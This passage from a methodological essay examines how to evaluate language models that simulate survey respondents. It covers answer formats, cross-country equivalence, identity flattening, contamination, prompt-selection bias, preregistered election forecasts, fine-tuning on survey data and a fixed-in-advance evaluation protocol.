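2. After each paraphrase, read the model's probability for every answer phrase, such as "very important", and average the results.
3. Estimate how probable the model finds the same phrases in neutral text that doesn't raise the subject.
4. Divide the averages by these neutral probabilities, and rescale them to add up to 100%.
5. Compare the result with each country's answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the sum of absolute differences between shares.

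If $q_k$ is the averaged probability of phrase $k$ and $b_k$ its neutral probability, the fourth step gives

$$q_k^*=\frac{q_k/b_k}{\sum_j q_j/b_j}.$$

Johnson added this correction because the models favoured phrases such as "very important" whatever the question. It can reverse the majority answer. Suppose a model gives "very important" 70% and "not very important" 30%, and the neutral probabilities are 80% and 20%. The corrected shares are 37% and 63%. This reversal is justified only if the neutral text really was neutral.

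Johnson tested early Google models in 2021 and 2022, so the method is more interesting than the scores. Changing only the way of measuring moved PaLM-62B's position on an axis from traditional to secular values from 0.29 with single prompts to 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.78 after the correction.

PaLM's answers on belief in hell were closest to those of Americans, while its answers on accepting gay neighbours were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese. When Johnson combined ten questions into a position on two axes, the model's position was near those of Spain and Luxembourg. Whether a model appears to have "American values" or "Spanish values" may therefore also depend on how the evaluator chooses and combines questions.

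### A few questions standing in for values

Critics can object that a fixed list of questions is a limited measure of what people value. The best defence is that survey researchers have used these questions for decades, and that the two axes Johnson used have stayed stable across successive waves of the World Values Survey. But that stability was found in people, whose answers about the importance of God help researchers predict their other answers. A model's answers to different questions can be linked quite differently, as the previous section showed.

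A good score on one subject is also weak evidence of a good score on another. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its distance from real answers by 0.187 on religion and science, compared with 0.073 over all questions. On trust in institutions, it greatly overestimated how far India was above the world average and failed to predict China's unusually high trust. An evaluator can partly answer the objection by reporting results for each subject and claiming a match only on the subjects tested.

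### The same answer in different countries

Comparing countries requires measurement equivalence: people with the same attitude must choose the same answer wherever they live. Translation and local habits in using a scale can both prevent this. For example, people in two countries could have identical attitudes but answer differently because those in one country avoid the ends of the scale.

| Share giving each answer (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
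|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second country | 5 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 5 |

A model that matches the first country exactly has a Wasserstein distance of 0.30 steps from the second, although its answers fit both countries' attitudes equally well. Similar answers can also come from different attitudes. Johnson notes that PaLM's restrictive answers on abortion resembled American ones, and that people in the United States and Nigeria give restrictive answers for different reasons. A low divergence doesn't show which reasons a model would give.

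This matters to anyone who ranks countries by how close a model is to their values, but not to someone who only wants to predict survey results, since those results will include local habits. One partial solution is to compare the order of countries' scores instead of the distances between scores. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) describes an extreme case, the Values Survey Module based on Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures. Each of its scores includes a constant that the researcher chooses, so a model's distance from a country's published score has no fixed value. Adding 20 points to the constant could turn a large gap into a perfect match, but it wouldn't change the order of the countries.

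### The answer format

The August 2026 study *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether changing the answer format changes the attitudes measured. It put 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA to three small models. In the closed format, the models chose one of the original options. In the Likert format, they rated their agreement with a separate statement for each option. In the open format, they replied freely, and a larger model assigned each reply to an option. The table gives the normalised Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the American public's.

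| Model | Closed | Likert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.203 | 0.161 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.122 | 0.272 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.271 |

Mistral comes first in the closed format and last in the Likert format, and Gemma does the opposite. Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers turned the Likert ratings into a distribution. They averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1, so a model that gives every option a middling rating gets nearly equal shares, which tend to score well on the Wasserstein distance. In addition, the public answered only the closed version. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the formats measure different things than that Gemma's views are more typical.

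A second test avoids this problem because it needs no human distribution. It asked models questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer, such as whether a boy or a girl was bad at maths. A bias score of 0 means no net preference for the stereotype, and 100 means that the model always chooses it. Mistral went from the highest score of the three models in the closed format (16.4) to the lowest in the open format (1.4), mainly because it declined to pick anyone. In the Likert format, Gemma's score was practically zero even though 24% of its ratings strongly favoured the stereotype, because about as many favoured the opposite answer just as strongly.

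Survey researchers have long known that the format changes people's answers too. An evaluator who wants to predict a survey should therefore use that survey's format. The open format is closer to real use when the claim is about how a model treats men and women in conversation, but the score then depends on how accurately someone classifies the replies.

### How members of a group describe themselves

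A simulation can correctly estimate the share of a group that opposes a policy and still attribute the wrong reasons to them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, looked for this in free-text answers. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, they collected answers from members and from outsiders who tried to answer as a member would. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the answers of four models from 2023 were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'.

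When the question was what it is like to have a given identity in America, the simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions where identity was relevant but didn't determine the answer, such as one about immigration, this was true in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, but in 32 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision. GPT-4, answering as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

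Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People writing online seldom state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. They also argue that training rewards the most likely continuation and so hides differences within a group. The section on population groups covers measurements of this effect in survey answers.

Newer models may do better, and an answer that is closer to an imitation can still be close to what group members say. Wang and colleagues also found that giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often made its answers more like those of Black participants, though not fully. But no measure of distance between response distributions would have detected the problem, because multiple-choice answers contain no reasons.

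### From answers to conduct

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does without a list of options. In Durmus and colleagues' test, the model answered the question about sex between unmarried people with "depends on the situation", then added that as an AI system it doesn't make moral judgements. Scoring only the chosen option counts the reply as a moral opinion and ignores the disclaimer.

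*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models make decisions on behalf of organisations. In one domain, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the organisation's own. Such models could make different decisions in cases the test didn't include, so even correct decisions can be misleading.

Elle examined an earlier stage, the reward models that grade a language model's replies during preference training. The order of demographic groups in OpinionQA, from best to worst matched, was similar across seven reward models (average rank correlation 0.67), so training with any of them might favour the same people's opinions. However, people with incomes below $30,000 were among the best matched, so the bias towards groups with evenly spread answers, described earlier, may explain part of this order. Elle's evidence consists of scores for survey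 answers and doesn't show how a language model trained with these reward models would behave.

Survey questions are still useful despite these doubts. With little effort, they can reveal a large mismatch, which is a sign that a model may treat some people's views as odd. But a claim about behavior needs a test on the task itself, in which the model and members of the population decide the same cases.

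### Two checks that need little human data

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) studied one such task, the choice of which claims fact-checkers should examine first. They asked nine models to answer as men, as women and as an average person, rating from 1 to 6 how much a claim could harm particular groups. Their two checks are meant to be used before anyone pays for a large survey.

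The first check is logical consistency. If $\mu$ is the average simulated rating of a claim, there should be a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$\mu_{\text{average}}=w\,\mu_{\text{men}}+(1-w)\,\mu_{\text{women}}.$$

A strong version also requires the same $w$ for every claim on a topic. Suppose men, women and the average person give 2, 4 and 3 for one claim, and 3, 5 and 4.8 for another. Both claims pass the weak version, but the answers to the first imply that half the population are men, while the answers to the second imply that a tenth are.

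Neumann and colleagues ran 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt on four divisive topics. Only 12 placed the average person's rating between men's and women's on at least 80% of claims, and only 19 were compatible with a fixed weighting of the two. A model can fail the first, weaker test because of noise. If it gives men, women and the average person the same opinion, random variation decides which of the three ratings is in the middle, and the average person's will be there only about a third of the time. Some failures may therefore reflect a missing gender difference plus noise. Allowing a small margin around the range between men's and women's ratings would separate these failures from the others.

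The second check is whether the ratings match stakeholders' expectations. For example, men and women should give similar ratings to "A circle is round" and different ones to claims about abortion. The table shows how much higher women's ratings were than men's. The human figures come from comparing the paper's two sets of results.

| | People in a small survey | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
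|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious claims | about 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Abortion claims | about 1.8 | 3.42 | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.10 |

No model met both expectations. GPT-3.5 produced gender differences even in statements about circles, while GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini produced almost none on abortion. The check tests only whether a difference exists, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 both pass on abortion, although one produced nearly twice the real difference and the other a quarter of it. Expectations can also be stereotypes, and a simulation that exaggerates them will pass. Neumann and colleagues therefore also compared the models with about 1,600 human ratings, which revealed errors in the size of the differences.

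Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet every expectation tested. But it passed only 19% of the thresholds in the weak consistency check, compared with 44% for ordinary prompts. A team that used only the expectations check would have missed the lower consistency.

### What an evaluator can add

The easiest addition is to also ask each value question in an open form. Two people can assign a sample of the replies to the survey's options, and their labels can be used to check how reliably a model classifies the rest. Refusals and "it depends" replies need separate categories. The answer-format study counted explicit refusals, neutral replies that fitted no option, and irrelevant replies all as "refused", although they mean different things.

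An evaluator can then mix simulated free-text answers with real ones from group members and imitations by outsiders, and ask members to rate how well each describes their own reasons, without telling them which is which. The real answers' ratings serve as the reference score. Members will disagree, so the evaluator needs enough judges to report the spread of ratings as well as the average.

Asking each question in several wordings shows how much of a result comes from the phrasing. The wordings should include reversed versions, since Johnson found that an early Google model gave divergent answers about family when "important" was changed to "unimportant". If a model's distance from one country ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 steps across wordings, and its distance from another ranges from 0.3 to 0.4, the evaluator can't say which country the model is closer to. For a claim about prediction, the main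 score should still use the survey's own wording, because that is the question people answered.

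## Whether a result carries over to new questions, prompts and models

An evaluator can only score a simulation against answers people have already given, but the survey a client wants to replace has no answers yet. A good score on an old survey may not carry over to a new one. The model's training data may include the old survey's published results, or the researcher may have chosen the prompt that happened to score best. Opinion may have changed since the old survey, and the provider may have replaced the model version that was tested.

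### Results the model may have read

If a model's training data includes a poll showing that 62% of Americans support a policy, the model can reproduce that percentage without being able to predict opinion on a policy nobody has polled. A score on a published survey therefore mixes recall with prediction.

Psychological questionnaires carry a similar risk. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the items, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a given score. A model that recognises a questionnaire may therefore answer its items more consistently than it would answer new ones.

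Asking a model to recite a published table is a weak test of memory. The models in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* declined, but they could still have adjusted figures they partly remembered. A better test uses percentages that nobody has published. The same paper calculated some from a 2024 US survey about life events, for three narrow groups that each shared four traits. Reusing the published national figures for these groups gave an average error of 7.0 points, and neither a simulated panel nor a direct request for the group's percentages did better.

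The direct request had an average error of 6.3 points on published national results, compared with 12.4 for the panels. This success didn't carry over to narrow groups, perhaps because the model may have remembered the published results. But narrow groups are also harder to predict, so the difference doesn't prove that memory was the cause.

### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

Cummins's 252 set-ups differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much it was told about each person, and whether it answered the items together or separately. All of these choices were defensible. The 85 people had completed two scales, one on whether people get what they deserve (belief in a just world) and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The table shows how much the set-ups' results differed.

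| What the set-up had to reproduce | Human reference | Range across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of people, just world (rank correlation) | 1 if perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking of people, gut feelings (rank correlation) | 1 if perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distribution, just world (normalised Wasserstein) | 0.05 between two halves | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distribution, gut feelings (normalised Wasserstein) | 0.03 between two halves | 0.03 to 0.12 |
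| Correlation between the scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The Wasserstein ranges cover the middle 95% of set-ups, and the others run from the lowest to the highest.

No set-up was best on every measure. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the two scales. A set-up's fit to one scale's distribution barely predicted its fit to the other's. Small changes to a set-up also affected its results. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 came closest to the real correlation, giving 0.24. The same set-up gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

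Some of this variation is noise. A correlation among 85 simulated people has a typical error of about 0.1, so even if the 232 set-ups that gave a usable correlation were equally good, their correlations might range from about −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range was twice as wide. The human correlation is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so nobody can be sure which set-up was the most accurate.

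Picking the set-up with the best of many noisy scores makes it look better than it is. Suppose 50 set-ups all have a true error of 0.20 scale steps, and chance independently moves each measured error by about 0.03. The lowest measured error will then be around 0.13. Cummins showed this problem by choosing the best set-up on half of the 85 people and testing it on the rest. The chosen set-up's error in the correlation between the scales rose from 0.003 on the first half to 0.381 on the second.

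Cummins also repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' original analyses, which compared the associations among eleven political and demographic variables in real and simulated data. In the original, GPT-3's associations correlated with the human ones at 0.72. Across the 53 usable set-ups out of 66, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best set-up's correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80 on new people, a much smaller drop than in the earlier analysis, probably because there were 500 respondents instead of 85. But GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same temperature and full information about each person had done worse than most set-ups at recovering the correlation between the two scales, so these settings don't work well for every analysis.

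### Predictions made before the answers existed

If predictions are registered before a survey is run, the model can't have memorized the answers and the researcher can't choose a prompt to fit them. Bafna and colleagues registered their Baltimore predictions along with six tests and a pass mark for each. GPT-4.1 passed four of the tests, which covered ranking the questions by average answer and by the differences between city and county residents, Black and White residents, and full-time workers and the unemployed. It failed the test on the spread of answers and the one on the difference between conservatives and liberals, where the real ranking was mostly noise.

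Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation's averages had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real ones, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines built from the previous year's answers. This is good evidence that a simulation can help screen new questions, but it comes from 22 questions in one area, and the confidence interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

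Verasight's tests were less encouraging. The company tried to build the strongest system it could, as Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They drew 1,000 people from census records, estimated each person's politics from about 15,000 Verasight interviews, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points.

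| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are about as large as the difference you would expect between two polls of 1,000 people. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval thousands of times, and party, ideology and past vote predict the answer almost completely. Novelty can't be the only problem with the other questions, because although the events in Venezuela happened after the model's training, statehood for Washington, D.C. is an old issue. The system seems to do well where party determines the answer and badly elsewhere. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7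 points.

Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits from results like these, but the test favored the simulation in one respect. The researchers tried several versions of the system on the same questions they report, and having the model reason step by step cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The final figure may therefore somewhat understate the error, for the reason Cummins gives.

Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate elections avoided this by freezing its forecasts five weeks before the vote. For each of 14 states, the company created 1,000 personas, in a mix that matched the 2024 election results, and used a GPT-6 model to estimate how they would vote. The table uses preliminary returns to compare the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

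| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square, points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Part of each error is a lean shared by all the states, which is 5.7 points for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls. Removing it leaves $\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}\approx 6.0$ points for the simulation and $\sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}\approx 5.1$ for the polls. The simulation was therefore worse on both the overall swing and the differences between states, but 14 races are too few to make the gap between 6.0 and 5.1 convincing. A forecast that shifted each state's 2024 result by the national swing would be a useful third column, because comparing the simulation with it would show what the language model added.

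Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), an academic team with no commercial interest in surveys, also got poor results in *Polling Without People*. They gave their personas biographies, memories of events and news to read, then simulated the 2026 vote for the House of Representatives. They estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail moved the estimate in the direction the polls suggested, but much too far. Their simulation leaned towards Democrats, whereas Verasight's leaned towards Republicans, so a forecaster can't correct the results by subtracting a standard political bias.

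### What the makers say

Ben Warner, co-founder of the synthetic research company Electric Twin, argues in *AI polls are fake polls* that failures in academic studies don't show that a better-funded system must fail. His company averages predictions from several models and prompts, and he shared a comparison in which it beat a published academic method. His argument is sound because a test covers only the system tested. For the same reason, one company's success is no evidence for another's product. Warner doubts that such a system would beat asking people how they will vote.

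Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations for companies such as McDonald's, invites clients to test it by handing over an old survey, which it reruns without seeing the results (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*). If the client never published the survey, this is a better test than a public benchmark. But co-founder Ned Koh's main example compares the simulation with what people do, rather than with their survey answers. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Aaru's simulation gave about 40%, and Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%.

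A simulation that predicted behaviour better than a survey does would be valuable. But if it can succeed by either matching the survey or contradicting it, it can hardly fail, so the client has to choose beforehand whether the target is the survey or behaviour. *AI polls are fake polls* points out that the report by Aaru and EY involved no prediction made in advance. Aaru did publish forecasts before the 2024 presidential election. On the eve of the election, it had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Its overall odds were less unusual. Two days earlier, it gave her a 50.5% chance of winning, while the polling-based Silver Bulletin forecast gave her 48.2%.

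### Correcting a simulation with real answers

If a model's errors follow a pattern, some real answers may be enough to correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that predicts the real share of each answer from the model's share, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. On questions left out of the fitting, this raised OpinionQA's alignment score in 95% of their set-ups, by 16 points out of 100 on average. One to ten real distributions were usually enough.

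These gains may have little to do with the models. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and readout had exactly the same score after correction, 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. That would happen if the regression returned a constant regardless of the model's output, which rescaling turns into equal shares for every option. Equal shares score well on this measure, as the section on distances showed, so the equal-share score should also be reported beside any corrected score. The correction also affected groups differently, with average scores on one survey rising from 70 to 81 for Central Africa but falling from 86 to 84 for Northern Europe.

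Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions and the real answers of 22 US groups. They tested the models on new topics from OpinionQA and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for the largest model.

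| | New topics | New survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers (noise floor) | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the best prompt's error and the noise floor on new topics, and half of it on the new survey. For a smaller model, training helped almost as much with groups left out of the training data as with those included. The remaining error is about three times the noise floor. Some test questions come from earlier surveys than the training data, so the results don't show that the model can predict later opinion.

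Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on other countries and questions. In one version of the test, they put the wrong country in the prompt, a control that more studies should copy. The table shows how closely Llama 3 8B Instruct matched the response distributions of eight African countries not used in its training, measured as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

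| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| After training, wrong country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| After training, right country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |

New questions were harder for the model than new countries. On the new questions, it made more than four fifths of its gain even when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what it learned was how people in general spread their answers, not how countries differ. Cao and colleagues also found that the trained models' answers varied less between countries than real answers do, and advise caution in using any of these models to simulate surveys.

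The Baltimore study tested a fine-tuned model on questions nobody had yet answered. Training GPT-4.1 on the 2025 survey improved its ranking of the new questions by spread of answers from 0.31 to 0.44, but its ranking by average answer stayed about the same (0.71 before training and 0.69 after). Morris and colleagues point out that, for opinions about new events, collecting the training data would mean running the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

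### Training on one score and testing on another

Testing a model on held-out questions shows whether it has learned more than the training answers, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the score itself. A model trained to lower a score will do so in the easiest way, even if the change doesn't matter to the user.

If a model is trained to minimize the error in the average answer, it can reach zero error on the human distribution H from the earlier examples, which has a mean of 3.15, by having 85% of simulated respondents answer 3 and 15% answer 4. It will also reach zero error on new questions if it has learned to predict means. But the simulated distribution's Wasserstein distance from H is 0.80 steps, worse than simulations A, B and C.

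Suh and colleagues' comparison includes Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several fine-tuned models and aims to predict each group's most common answer. It reduced the error rate on that task from 73% to 56%, but its Wasserstein distance on the same questions was 0.285, far worse than the 0.178 from giving every answer an equal share.

A strictly proper score is a safer training target, but no trained model reaches its minimum, and the choice of score determines which errors remain. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both trained with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model heavily for leaving out common answers but ignores the order of the answer scale. The Wasserstein distance takes that order into account, so testing with it checks what the training ignored. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a weaker check because it also ignores the order.

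A model can score better on a test when it is trained on a different measure from the one used for scoring. Cao and colleagues trained one model with each of four objectives and compared the results by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training on Kullback–Leibler divergence gave the best results on every test set, ahead of training on Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### An evaluation fixed in advance

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by making the decisions in the right order:

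1. Write down what the simulation is for, which match that use depends on, and the score, readout, baseline and tolerance. If the model has been trained or corrected on one score, choose a different one for the test.
2. List every set-up worth trying, including models, prompts and temperatures, before running any of them.
3. Divide the available questions into two sets, and use only the first to choose a set-up or fit a correction. Keep all versions of a question, and all items of one scale, in the same set.
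4. Register the chosen set-up and its predictions publicly, with a date, before the survey begins. If that is impossible, test on a survey that began after the model's training ended, and switch off web search.
5. Collect the real answers, run the planned analysis once, and compare the result with the tolerance.
6. Report the scores of all the set-ups on the list, including those that produced refusals or unusable answers, and mark the one chosen in advance.

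The third step has to separate whole questions, not just people or countries. If the model has seen how Kenyans answered a question, predicting how Nigerians answered it is much easier than predicting answers to a new question, as Cao and colleagues' results show. The first set also needs enough respondents, or the evaluator will choose a set-up by luck, as happened with the 85 people.

For the sixth step, Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the results of all the set-ups in order from worst to best. If 40 of 50 set-ups meet the tolerance, the choice of set-up hardly matters, but if only three do, the result depends on choices that another researcher might reasonably have made differently.

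A passing result applies only to the model version tested. Verasight cites a study by Bisbee and others in which the same prompt gave different results over three months. Newer versions aren't reliably better. When Verasight moved to GPT-5 and gave it more information about each person, the estimate of voting intention improved but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse. The evaluator should therefore use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, as Bafna and colleagues did. Whenever the version changes, the evaluator should repeat the test and refit any correction. Each repeat needs recent questions with unpublished answers, because the new version may have been trained on the old ones. A company that relies on simulated respondents will therefore have to keep surveying some real people.
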